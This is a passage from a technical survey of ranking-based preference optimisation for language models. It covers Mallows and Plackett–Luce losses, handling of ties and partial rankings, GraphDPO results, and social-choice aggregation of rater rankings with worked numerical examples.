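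The last row of the table gives a way to test the models. If two thirds of raters prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C, Plackett–Luce predicts odds of 4:1 for A over C, the Kendall version 3.2:1, and Mallows-RMJ 2:1. If agreement among raters stayed the same as the quality gap grew, that would be evidence for Mallows-RMJ. Such constant agreement is hard to believe when one output is excellent and another is gibberish, but it could be roughly true among outputs of similar quality.

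For a full ranking, the negative log-likelihood is $-\log \phi(x)$ times the distance, plus a constant. As a function of the implicit rewards it is a staircase, flat except where two outputs swap places, so its gradient cannot guide training. Tang and Feng replace each step with a logistic curve:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMJ}} = -\log \phi(x) \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (n-i)\,\sigma(g_{i+1} - g_i).$$

They estimate $\phi(x)$ from the entropy of the language model's next-token predictions, as MallowsPO does. A prompt whose average entropy is 1% of the maximum gets twice the weight of one at 10%. This entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, which may differ from how much raters disagree about whole answers.

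With smoothing, the loss again depends partly on the size of the reward gaps, since a wider gap in the right direction still lowers it. Smoothing also weakens the gradient on pairs that the policy gets badly wrong. If the implicit rewards contradict the label by 5, the slope of $\sigma$ is 0.007, whereas DPO's weight on the same pair is 0.993. A mislabelled pair then has little effect on training, but serious errors in the policy are also harder to correct. Tang and Feng suggest that reliance on order may explain their good benchmark results, though the shape of the smoothed curve could be just as important.

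The loss uses only adjacent pairs from each ranking. This gives wrong estimates of the outputs' strengths if the rankings follow a Plackett–Luce model, but under Mallows-RMJ the weighted count of adjacent mistakes gives the correct likelihood. Whether a way of splitting rankings into pairs is biased therefore depends on how the rankings arose.

At the first training step, the update is the same as if the list recorded only the best output. The slopes are all 1/4, so for a list of four the derivatives are −3/4 for the best output and +1/4 for each of the others, times $-\log\phi(x)$. The order of the other outputs starts to affect training only once the implicit rewards differ.

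### Several latent orderings

All the models so far assume one underlying order or one set of rewards. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption on language models, which now rank much of the training data. They asked seven open-weight models to choose between every pair from sets of 50 items. Two tasks were factual, comparing city populations and isotope half-lives. The others were to pick the funnier joke and decide whom a runaway car should hit.

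The test uses a property called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at a rate no lower than the larger of those two rates. Every probability model that gives each item one score and adds independent noise from a single distribution has this property. The language models' choices violated it more often than sampling noise could explain, even when the prompt wording and option order were fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

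Chawla and colleagues explain such cycles as a mixture. Before each comparison, the model draws ordering $m$ with probability $\pi_m$ and then follows that ordering's own scores $\theta_m$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_m \pi_m \left[\frac{\alpha_m}{2} + (1-\alpha_m)\,\sigma(\theta_{im} - \theta_{jm})\right].$$

The term $\alpha_m$ allows for answers picked at random. The mixture often predicted held-out choices better than a single ordering did. The effective number of orderings ranged from 1.0 to 4.9, and the same model could need one for moral dilemmas and three for jokes.

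The highest counts are somewhat doubtful. In simulations, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five. Some models also needed four or more orderings for the factual tasks, which have only one right order. Those orderings may reflect different rules of thumb or errors rather than different values.

A mixture of preferences can be detectable from full rankings but not from pairwise comparisons. Suppose a judge follows strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C half the time, and 1, 2 and 4 the other half. Every pair is then an even split, as if the judge were indifferent. But the orders A, B, C and C, B, A each have a probability of 0.214, and the other four have 0.143 each, whereas an indifferent judge would give all six 0.167. Rankings that cluster around two or more different orders are therefore evidence of a mixture.

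A mixture of Plackett–Luce models is simply the weighted sum of their ranking probabilities:

$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_n \mid x) = \sum_m \pi_m \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{e^{r_m(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{n} e^{r_m(x,y_j)}}.$$

DPO cannot use it directly, because a single policy supplies only one implicit reward per output. In the example, minimising the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss would give nearly equal strengths, with B about 6% above the other two. The policy would barely change from the reference model, although the judge has clear preferences on every occasion. The same would happen if each of the two orderings came from a different group of people.

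### The robust Plackett–Luce loss

Developers can train against the worst possible errors in the rankings instead of modelling how errors arise. Wu and colleagues do this with a robust version of the Plackett–Luce loss. They keep the prompt and the list fixed and minimise the largest expected loss that could result from moving a share $\rho$ of the probability from the recorded ranking $\sigma^\star$ to any other rankings.

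The adversary's best move is simple. Expected loss is a weighted average, so it pays to put the whole share on the single ranking with the highest loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\sigma^\star) + \rho \max_{\sigma}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\sigma).$$

Sorting the outputs by implicit reward in ascending order gives this worst ranking. If A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, the labelled ranking is A, B, C, and $\rho = 0.1$, the robust loss is 0.9 × 0.965 + 0.1 × 3.045 = 1.173.

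The second term also stops the gaps from growing without limit, because wider gaps lower the loss on the recorded ranking but raise it on the reverse. With $\rho = 0.1$, the loss for a pair is lowest when the strengths are in the ratio 9 : 1. Label smoothing that treats each label as 10% likely to be wrong would give the same ratio. For a triple, the loss is lowest at about 48 : 10 : 1.

The adversary describes rater error poorly because it always reverses the policy's entire order, whereas near-ties mostly lead raters to swap neighbouring outputs. The robust loss suits data in which a small share of rankings is badly wrong, for instance when a judge misread the scale or a reward model put a terrible output first. Re-ranking a sample of lists would show which kind of error is more common. If most changes are swaps of neighbours, a Kendall-type Mallows model fits the errors better.

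## Ties and partial rankings

The Plackett–Luce loss needs a strict order of all the outputs, and longer lists are less likely to have one. A judge who scores on a coarse scale gives some outputs the same score. If ten scores are equally common, two outputs tie 10% of the time, a list of four contains at least one tie 50% of the time, and a list of eight does 98% of the time. A pass-or-fail test has only two results, so every list of three or more contains a tie.

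Developers who train on pairs often discard ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3 dropped pairs of responses that were similar in quality, and that those of Qwen2 kept only the best and worst of several samples. Discarding every list with a tie becomes very wasteful as lists get longer, and would remove 98% of the lists of eight in the example above.

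A ranking can also be partial because raters ranked only their favourites, or because two programs pass different halves of a test suite, so that neither is better overall.

### Breaking ties arbitrarily

Suppose A and A′ are both correct answers with equal implicit rewards, and the training code labels A the winner. The derivative of the DPO loss is then −1/2 with respect to A's reward and +1/2 with respect to A′'s, just as it would be if A′ were wrong. These derivatives shrink as the gap between the rewards widens but never change sign, so training keeps lowering the reward of A′ relative to that of A, even though both answers are correct.

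If the code instead picks the winner at random each time it uses the pair, the average derivative for A is $\sigma(g_A - g_{A'}) - \tfrac12$. This is zero when the implicit rewards are equal and otherwise pulls them together. Random labels therefore give the right target on average, but each update moves the two rewards apart or together at random, which adds noise.

Arbitrary tie-breaking in a list can even push an output in the wrong direction. For a list of eight, the first Plackett–Luce update raises the top five outputs and lowers the bottom three. If two of the eight answers are correct, the update raises three wrong answers, and if seven are correct, it lowers two correct ones.

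Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of near-ties on DPO with a 7-billion-parameter translation model. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality metric. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a near-tie, treating the higher-scoring translation as the winner. Training on both kinds of pair gave worse translations than training on the clear pairs alone, at almost every distance from the reference model. They found the same result for summarisation, where they had to use a DPO-trained model to identify the near-ties.

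The near-ties also kept the policy closer to the reference model, which the formula for the ideal DPO policy may explain. If raters split evenly between two outputs, the outputs have equal implicit rewards, so the ideal policy keeps the reference model's ratio between their probabilities rather than making them equal.

Chen, Yang and colleagues also tried giving ties their own probability. One version uses the Rao–Kupper model from 1967, in which a rater names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold $a$. With $d = g_w - g_l$,

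$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma(d - a), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2a} - 1)\,\sigma(d-a)\,\sigma(-d-a).$$

The experiments used $a = \log 3$, so that two equally good outputs tie half the time. On a pair labelled as a tie, the gradient pulls $d$ towards zero. With this loss, adding the near-ties did not cause the drop in performance seen with DPO. The same was true of the Davidson model, in which the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. Both models cover only pairs, so a list has to be split into pairs first.

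### Top-k and single-best rankings

Sometimes the data give a reliable order for the best few outputs and none for the rest. Plackett–Luce handles this exactly, because it builds a ranking from the top. Add up the probabilities of all full rankings that begin with $y_1, \dots, y_k$. The factors for the later choices sum to 1, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{top-}k} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{n} e^{g_j}}\right].$$

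The unranked outputs stay in every denominator, so the policy learns that they are worse than the top $k$, but no term ranks them against each other. Setting $k = n-1$ gives the full-ranking loss of Rafailov and colleagues, and setting $k = 1$ only compares the best output with the rest.

Chen, Tan and colleagues introduced the single-best form as S-DPO in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2025) used the general form, which they called KPO, in *K-order Ranking Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*. Tang and Feng derived both forms within their RCPO framework.

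The first update on a list of four shows how they differ (a negative derivative raises the implicit reward):

| Loss | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best | −3/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 |
| Top 2 | −3/4 | −5/12 | +7/12 | +7/12 |
| Full ranking | −3/4 | −5/12 | +1/12 | +13/12 |

The top-2 loss gives each of the bottom two outputs the average of their derivatives under the full loss. This removes noise without losing information if the order of those two is arbitrary, but discards useful information if the order is reliable. When all the true rewards are equal, the best output carries 39% of the information in a full ranking of four, and the top two carry 74%. In a ranking of eight, these shares fall to 17% and 33%.

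S-DPO was designed for recommendation, where a language model picks the title a user will choose next. Each training example contains one chosen title and several random others, with no order among these losers. The loss pushes each loser down in proportion to its strength, so a loser with strength 8 gets four times the push of a loser with strength 2. If the winner's strength is 2, separate DPO pairs would give those losers weights of 0.8 and 0.5, so S-DPO concentrates much more on the strongest losers.

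Cai and colleagues argue that the order of low-ranked items is unreliable because users pay little attention to them. They also set $k$ for each query to the number of candidates that the reference model scores above a threshold. Training starts with queries that have a small $k$ and moves on to those with a larger $k$.

They tested the losses on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that ranked 20 candidates per query. On MovieLens, KPO put the right film first in 55.8% of lists, compared with 54.7% for the full ranking loss, 53.7% for S-DPO and 52.6% for DPO. These percentages imply only 95 test lists, so each method beat the next by one list. On product searches, KPO reached an NDCG@10 of 0.763, compared with 0.753 for both DPO and the full ranking loss and 0.748 for S-DPO. KPO did best on both tasks, but by small margins, and S-DPO did no better than DPO overall.

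Cai and colleagues also prove that the ideal KPO policy orders the top $k$ more accurately than the ideal S-DPO policy. The proof assumes that S-DPO learns nothing about the order of the losers, which is true if the judge always picks the same winner. If rankings are drawn from a Plackett–Luce model, however, every output sometimes comes first, and how often each one does determines all the strengths. Both losses then lead to the same policy, and KPO's only advantage is that it needs less data to reach it.

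The Mallows-RMJ model of Tang and Feng has a top-$k$ form too:

$$-\log\phi(x)\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}(n-i)\,\sigma(g_{i+1}-g_i) + \sum_{j>k}\sigma(g_j - g_k)\right].$$

The method compares adjacent outputs within the top $k$, then compares the $k$-th output with every unranked output. In Tang and Feng's experiments, a larger $k$ did not reliably produce a better model.

### Groups whose inner order is unknown

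A top-$k$ ranking leaves only the bottom of the list unordered, but scores on a coarse scale can produce several groups, with an order between groups and none within them. *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference* (Ma, Yi and colleagues, 2021) treats such data as an incomplete record of a strict ranking. The likelihood is the total probability of all full rankings that fit the groups. If A and B, with strengths 4 and 2, form a group above C, with strength 1, the rankings that fit are A, B, C and B, A, C. Their probabilities are 0.381 and 0.229, so the likelihood is 0.610.

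The likelihood is a product with one factor for each group except the last. Each factor is the probability that every member of the group ranks above everything in the lower groups. Summing over orders directly takes $s!$ terms for a group of $s$ outputs, which exceeds $10^{18}$ when $s = 20$. Ma and colleagues replace the sum with an integral over one variable. For a group $S$ with strengths $v_i$, and a total strength $V$ in the groups below,

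$$P(S \succ \text{all lower groups}) = \int_0^1 \prod_{i \in S}\big(1 - u^{v_i/V}\big)\,du.$$

The formula follows from the exponential waiting times behind Plackett–Luce. Let $t$ be when the first of the lower outputs arrives, and let $u = e^{-Vt}$, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Output $i$ arrives before $t$ with probability $1 - u^{v_i/V}$. Multiplying these probabilities over the group and averaging over $u$ gives the integral.

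For a fixed numerical error, the computation this method requires grows with the cube of the group size, which makes it practical for the very large item sets that Ma and colleagues had in mind. Lists of language-model outputs are short enough that even the direct sum is feasible. In a list of eight, the largest possible upper group has seven members, which can be ordered in 5,040 ways, and multiplying out the integrand reduces the sum to 128 terms. Running the network on the eight outputs takes far more computation, so there is no computational reason to avoid the exact likelihood.

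Saying that the order of two outputs is unknown is a weaker claim than saying that they are tied. In the example with A and B above C, the derivatives of the loss are −0.13 for A, −0.30 for B and +0.43 for C. The update raises B more than A, but only because B is closer to C. Once A and B are both far above C, this loss does almost nothing to bring their implicit rewards together, whereas the Rao–Kupper loss on a tie would continue to pull them together.

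### GraphDPO

GraphDPO, from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, replaces the exact likelihood with a simpler loss. It works as follows:

1. Sample $n$ outputs from the current policy and score each one with a test.
2. Put outputs with equal scores in the same group, and order the groups by score.
3. For each output above the lowest group, compute the loss for choosing it from a set that contains only itself and the strictly worse outputs.
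4. Average these losses.

The loss for output $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{g_i}}{e^{g_i} + \sum_{j \text{ worse than } i} e^{g_j}}.$$

GraphDPO's loss has no term that compares outputs in the same group, so it doesn't train the policy to prefer one to another. If all the outputs have the same score, the loss for the prompt is zero. GraphDPO also puts incomparable outputs in one group, such as programs that pass the same number of tests but not the same ones. The full method adds a penalty for departing from the reference model, and this penalty falls to zero during training.

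Liu, Sun and colleagues give an example with eight programs. Two passed all the tests, three passed 60% and three passed none. Of the 28 pairs, 21 have a clear winner and seven are ties. The table compares the first update under three losses, with GraphDPO's terms summed instead of averaged:

| Tests passed | Strict Plackett–Luce, ties broken arbitrarily | Exact group likelihood | GraphDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
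| 100% | −0.88, −0.73 | −0.80 each | −0.86 each |
| 60% | −0.57, −0.37, −0.12 | −0.35 each | −0.46 each |
| None | +0.22, +0.72, +1.72 | +0.88 each | +1.04 each |

The strict loss pushes one failed program down almost eight times as hard as another, even though the two are tied. GraphDPO treats tied programs equally, and its derivatives are close to those of the exact likelihood.

Without ties, GraphDPO's loss equals the Plackett–Luce loss divided by $n-1$. With ties, it corresponds to a likelihood only under an independence assumption that Plackett–Luce does not satisfy. For A and B above C, with strengths 4, 2 and 1, GraphDPO multiplies the probability that A beats C, 4/5, by the probability that B beats C, 2/3. The product is 0.533, but the exact Plackett–Luce probability that both beat C is 0.610. The two wins are correlated because Plackett–Luce is equivalent to a race with random arrival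 times, in which a late arrival by C helps both A and B.

Liu, Sun and colleagues call the loss a surrogate and do not claim that it recovers true strengths, and it would not always do so. Suppose the groups came from random rankings of A, B and C, with the top two placed in the higher group and the last in the lower. A would then be in the higher group and C in the lower 5.8 times as often as the reverse, although A is only four times as strong as C. This matters less when the groups come from a deterministic test, which has no underlying strengths to recover.

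They trained two versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, one on mathematics and the other on programming, with eight outputs per prompt. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, MATH-500 harder competition problems, and APPS programming tasks. The strict Plackett–Luce loss in the table, which Liu, Sun and colleagues label PRO, is GraphDPO without the groups. SWEPO, another loss for several outputs, contrasts weighted groups of good and bad outputs.

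| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.9% | 32.8% | 44.2% |
| DPO, best against worst | 87.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
| Strict Plackett–Luce | 88.8% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| LambdaLoss | 89.7% | 85.4% | 69.0% |
| SWEPO | 91.3% | 85.0% | 67.4% |
| GraphDPO | 92.4% | 87.4% | 72.9% |
| GraphDPO with verified solutions | 92.8% | 88.9% | 73.8% |

GraphDPO scored highest on all three benchmarks. The strict list loss clearly beat DPO only on GSM8K, so using eight outputs instead of two brought little benefit on the other benchmarks until the loss handled ties properly. Without verified solutions, GraphDPO beat LambdaLoss on MATH-500 by two points, or ten of the 500 problems.

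Part of every method's large gain over the untrained model may come from learning to finish sooner. Answers on MATH-500 were limited to 2,000 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons at length, so the untrained model's score of 32.8% probably reflects answers that were cut off.

The results on GSM8K for different list sizes give the best evidence about ties:

| Outputs per prompt | Strict Plackett–Luce (one run) | GraphDPO | GraphDPO with verified solutions |
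|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.7% | 88.8% | 91.8% |
| 4 | 88.3% | 92.0% | 92.1% |
| 6 | | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| 8 | 88.7% | 92.4% | 92.8% |

When one of two outputs is right and the other is wrong, both losses are plain DPO. They differ only on ties, where both outputs are right or both are wrong, so the gap of 2.1 points at this list size probably comes from the strict loss training on ties. A model that solves each problem 81% of the time produces ties on 69% of prompts, and on more if some problems are easier than others. Most of the benefit of longer lists is already present with four outputs.

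The verified solution is a reference answer that GraphDPO places above every worse output. It adds 3.0 points with two outputs per prompt but only 0.3 with eight, when the model's own samples usually include a correct answer. When the same solution was added to the strict loss, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 88.3%.

GSM8K and MATH-500 have only right and wrong answers, so all the gains there come from two groups. APPS allows up to 11 levels. Liu, Sun and colleagues report that GraphDPO's improvement over the untrained model grew from 16.8 points on prompts with two levels to 36.2 on prompts with four or more, and they attribute the growth to the additional levels. But the 36.2 figure comes from 13 prompts, and the comparison doesn't include other losses, which might also have gained most on prompts with varied results. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, since the table lists all 400 prompts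 as having at least two levels while the text gives the share as 47%.

### Accuracy with ties

Ranking accuracy also needs a rule for ties. Chen and colleagues, who proposed exact match for lists, give one for pairs. If raters prefer one output, the policy has to give it the higher probability, as before. If they split evenly, the policy is right when

$$\big|\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big| < \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = 0.01.$$

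An absolute tolerance of 0.01 makes little sense for the probabilities of whole outputs. A text of 100 tokens with a typical token probability of 0.5 has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. Two such texts always fall within the tolerance, even if one is a billion times as probable as the other. Nearly every tie therefore counts as correct, so including ties should raise a model's accuracy. In the published results on Alpaca Farm, accuracy falls instead, with Llama 2 7B dropping from 42.1% without ties to 36.4% with them. The definition as printed can hardly have produced these figures.

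The tolerance is at least on a relevant scale for length-normalised probabilities, but its strictness depends on how predictable the texts are. Average log-probabilities per token of −1.00 and −1.05 correspond to probabilities of 0.368 and 0.350, which fail the test. Values of −3.00 and −3.15 are further apart but pass, because they correspond to probabilities of 0.050 and 0.043.

A tolerance on the difference between log-probabilities would avoid this problem, but it would still penalise a perfectly trained DPO policy, which keeps the reference model's probability ratio between tied outputs, however far that ratio is from one. Comparing implicit rewards matches DPO's objective, but an untrained policy, whose implicit rewards are all zero, would then get every tie right. Accuracy on ties measured this way is therefore useful only alongside accuracy on pairs with a clear winner.

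The Rao–Kupper model can be used to decide how close two outputs' implicit rewards must be to count as a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues classify a pair as a tie when the model gives a tie a higher probability than a win for either output. With $a = \log 3$, this happens when the implicit rewards differ by less than $\log(7/3)$, or about 0.85.

The simplest way to score a list with ties is to ignore the tied pairs and score only those with a clear winner. An exact match then requires every output to rank above all the strictly worse ones. A random order achieves this 1 time in 70 for a list of four correct and four wrong answers, compared with 1 in 40,320 for a strict ranking of eight. Because the chance level depends on how the outputs are grouped into ties, exact-match scores from lists with different groupings are not directly comparable.

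## Combining the rankings of several raters

With two outputs, the majority's choice defines the label. Chen and colleagues don't specify how to combine longer rankings when raters disagree, and two small examples show why majority voting doesn't solve this problem.

### Two panels of raters

Suppose three raters rank outputs A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two raters put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. These majorities form a Condorcet cycle, so any ranking of the three outputs contradicts at least one of them.

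A likelihood fit gives no order either. Each output comes first once, second once and last once, so the Plackett–Luce likelihood is highest when all three strengths are equal. The ideal policy then keeps the reference model's probability ratios among the three outputs, as it would if the raters couldn't tell them apart.

In the second panel, three raters have the order ABC and two have BCA. Now there is no cycle. A beats B by three to two and C by three to two, which makes it the Condorcet winner, an output that beats every other by majority. B beats C unanimously. The majorities agree on the order A, B, C, but several standard methods put B first:

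| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Borda count | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Strengths, all-pairs fit | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Strengths, Plackett–Luce fit | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

The Borda count gives an output one point each time a rater ranks another output below it. Output B scores well because all five raters ranked it above output C.

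With $\beta = 0.1$, the effect on a policy is large. If the raters had compared only A and B, the ideal DPO policy would multiply the reference model's odds of A over B by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. Once the list includes C, the all-pairs fit divides those odds by 21 and the Plackett–Luce fit divides them by 136, even though the raters' preferences between A and B are unchanged.

C sits directly below B in all five rankings, so it could simply be a slightly worse paraphrase of B.

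### Why the fit follows the Borda count

For the all-pairs loss, the agreement with Borda is a theorem. Suppose $m$ raters each rank the whole list, and let $B_i$ be the Borda count of output $i$. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$\sum_{j \ne i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{B_i}{m},$$

so the number of wins that the model expects for each output equals the average number it actually had. Adding ½ to both sides, for a tie of the output with itself, turns the left side into the same increasing function of $r_i$ for every output. A higher Borda count therefore means a higher reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give this proof and trace the central identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournaments.

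The proof works only if the reward can take any value for each output and the two outputs in each comparison are drawn in the same way. Full rankings guarantee the second condition.

The theorem also applies to datasets with one rater per list. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) states it for "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't in the model's input, such as who the rater was. A network that treats similar prompts alike will pool the judgements of the different people who labelled them.

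Other losses correspond to other voting rules. Suppose a share $p$ of raters ranks three outputs ABC and the rest rank them BCA. The all-pairs fit puts A first once $p$ exceeds two thirds, and the Plackett–Luce fit does so once $p$ exceeds 69%. The single-best loss uses only first places, so it puts A first once $p$ exceeds one half. Developers can also replace each pair's votes with the majority's label before training, as Halpern and colleagues say many prominent projects do. The fit then ranks outputs by the number of majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every preference-learning objective is implicitly a collective decision rule.

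### Kemeny's rule and Arrow's theorem

If the raters are all trying to report one correct order and sometimes make mistakes, choosing a rule is a statistical problem. Condorcet assumed that each rater orders each pair correctly with the same probability. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) recounts that the maximum-likelihood answer under this model is the Kemeny rule, which picks the order that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the raters. This order is also the best-fitting central ranking of a Mallows model with Kendall distance. For the panel of five, ABC has four disagreements, BAC five and BCA six, so the Kemeny rule picks ABC. For the panel of three, the raters' own orders tie with four disagreements each.

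Kemeny and Plackett–Luce assume different kinds of mistake, so they can rank different outputs first even when raters disagree only by mistake. If the raters want different things, there is no correct order to estimate.

Arrow's theorem, from 1951, rules out a fully satisfactory alternative. It concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one collective ranking, and it asks for two properties:

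- If everyone puts A above B, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B.

With two outputs and an odd number of raters, majority vote has both properties. With three or more outputs, only dictatorships, which copy one fixed rater's ranking, have both. Most voting rules lack the second property, as in the panel of five, where adding C changed the order of A and B.

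*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem directly to RLHF. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, caution that such results need adjusting before they are applied this way. One difference is that raters see only a few of the outputs a model could write, so the model has to generalise to outputs that nobody has ranked. A policy can also give different answers to the same prompt, while Arrow's theorem is about rules that produce a single order.

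### How often majorities cycle

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no votes are tied, some reward function agrees with every majority if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They also show that any cycle implies a cycle among three outputs, so checking all triples is enough. The panel of five passes this check, but the likelihood fits still went against the majority, so training may not find a reward function that agrees with every majority even when one exists.

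Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the list grows, assuming at least three raters whose rankings are random draws from a Plackett–Luce model with bounded strengths. For three outputs, they find by simulation that about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible orders produce a cycle.

With a panel of three raters and equally good outputs, a given triple of outputs forms a cycle with probability 1/18, or 5.6%. A list of four outputs contains four triples. A list of nine contains 84, of which 4.7 would be cyclic on average. If the outputs in a triple have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the probability of a cycle falls to 2.5%.

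But these cycles come from small panels. If enough raters drew their rankings from the same Plackett–Luce model, the stronger output in each pair would win the majority vote and the cycles would disappear. The theorem therefore exposes a problem with three-person majorities on long lists at least as much as a problem with reward models. A cycle that persists with thousands of raters requires groups of people with different preferences.

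There is little direct evidence on how often combining rankings of language-model outputs produces cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, but the candidates were language models and the voters were metrics such as accuracy and running time. A subject counted if any three of the six metrics produced a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) constructed cycles from UltraFeedback by choosing outputs that beat each other on different rating criteria. UltraFeedback's own rankings can't cycle because they come from scores averaged over four criteria, but averaging is itself a rule for merging those criteria.

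### Keeping one reward

The most common response is to train one reward model or one policy on the pooled data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats cycles mainly as labelling inconsistencies. Its pipeline directs more labelling effort to regions where a Bradley–Terry model fits badly, and corrects or down-weights labels that contradict a trusted reward model. Labels from this mix of people, language models and retrieved examples reached 93% agreement on objective items and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people alone. This supports the view that many conflicts are errors, but agreement can also rise when the pipeline overrides a minority who really disagree.

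The implied Borda rule can also be defended. In the panel of five, two raters put A last and none put B last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable outputs over polarising ones, though critics reply that it favours bland ones.

A more practical objection concerns near-copies among the outputs. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that the standard Bradley–Terry fit is not robust to them, and offer a repair that weights each output by how much of the space of possible outputs lies closest to it, so that outputs in a crowded region count for less. The repair requires a choice of how to measure closeness, and its guarantee assumes that raters' preferences change only gradually between similar outputs.

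The damage also depends on whether raters agree about the copies. If the five raters had ordered B and C at random instead of always preferring B, the average Borda counts would be 6 for A and 4.5 for each of the others, and the all-pairs fit would put A first.

The Borda theorem also stops applying when the reward can't be set freely for each output. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study linear rewards, which score an output by a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that for a broad class of convex losses, including Bradley–Terry, there are cases in which every rater prefers one output to another but the fitted reward ranks them in the opposite order. All comparisons share the same weights, so the weights that minimise the total loss can misorder a unanimous pair. This can't happen when the reward can be set freely, because the unanimously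 preferred output always has the higher Borda count. Ge and colleagues constructed their cases for the proof, so the theorem doesn't show how often this happens in a large network. Halpern and colleagues cite later work that extends the result to richer families of rewards.

Finally, a vote shows which output a rater prefers, but not how strongly. Suppose one rater's reward for A is 6 higher than for B, while two raters' rewards for B are 2 higher than for A. The average reward is higher for A, but under Bradley–Terry A wins only 41% of comparisons, so the fitted reward is higher for B. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that, for linear rewards and normally distributed features, the fit is a weighted average of the raters' preferences that gives less weight to strong preferences.

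### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should choose the voting rule deliberately. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the outputs in each list, a stated rule merges the rankings, and training uses the merged ranking. This ranking would also serve as the agreed ranking that exact-match accuracy requires.

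The choice can decide everything. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, of whom 4 have the order ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA:

- Borda gives C, B, A, with counts of 25, 24 and 20.
- Instant runoff removes the output with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The order is A, B, C.
- Ranked pairs starts from the majorities, which form a cycle, and drops the narrowest one, A over B. The order is B, C, A.

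A Plackett–Luce fit to the same votes agrees with Borda, with strengths of about 0.40 for C, 0.34 for B and 0.26 for A.

Ge and colleagues try to narrow the choice with two axioms: the result should respect unanimous preferences, and it should match the majority preferences whenever these form an order that the reward can express. For linear rewards, fitting to majority labels satisfies the majority axiom. However, they prove that a linear rule that uses only the majority winner of each comparison cannot always respect unanimous preferences. They then construct a rule that satisfies both axioms, a variant of Copeland restricted to rankings that respect unanimity.

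An open voting rule has drawbacks. Most preference datasets have one ranking per list, and collecting five costs five times as much. Merging the votes into a strict order also discards the margins, so training on the order ABC gives a three-to-two vote for A over B no less weight than a unanimous vote for B over C. Raters who know the rule can also exploit it. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who thinks an output deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. Reporting 0 lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to the rater's 3. Taking the median prevents this, but every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards a dishonest vote.

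### Modelling groups of raters separately

If the disagreement is between groups, developers can fit a separate reward for each group. For the panel of five, one reward would follow the ABC ranking and the other the BCA ranking. Developers can then let users choose between the two rewards, or sample from them in proportion to their support, which would give A 60% of the time and B 40%.

The groups are often unknown, and longer rankings help to find them, because with only one comparison per rater we can't distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of rater, and asking for the best of three outputs does nearly as well as one could hope. A full ranking of three outputs gives the best one and also the order of the other two.

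*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* objects that such methods change whose preferences are aggregated without fixing the failures of aggregation. The objection is right whenever one answer has to serve everybody. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) at least makes the decision about how to aggregate explicit. Its method learns separate rewards and combines them with a parameter that runs from $-\infty$, where only the least satisfied group counts, to $\infty$, where only the most satisfied one does.

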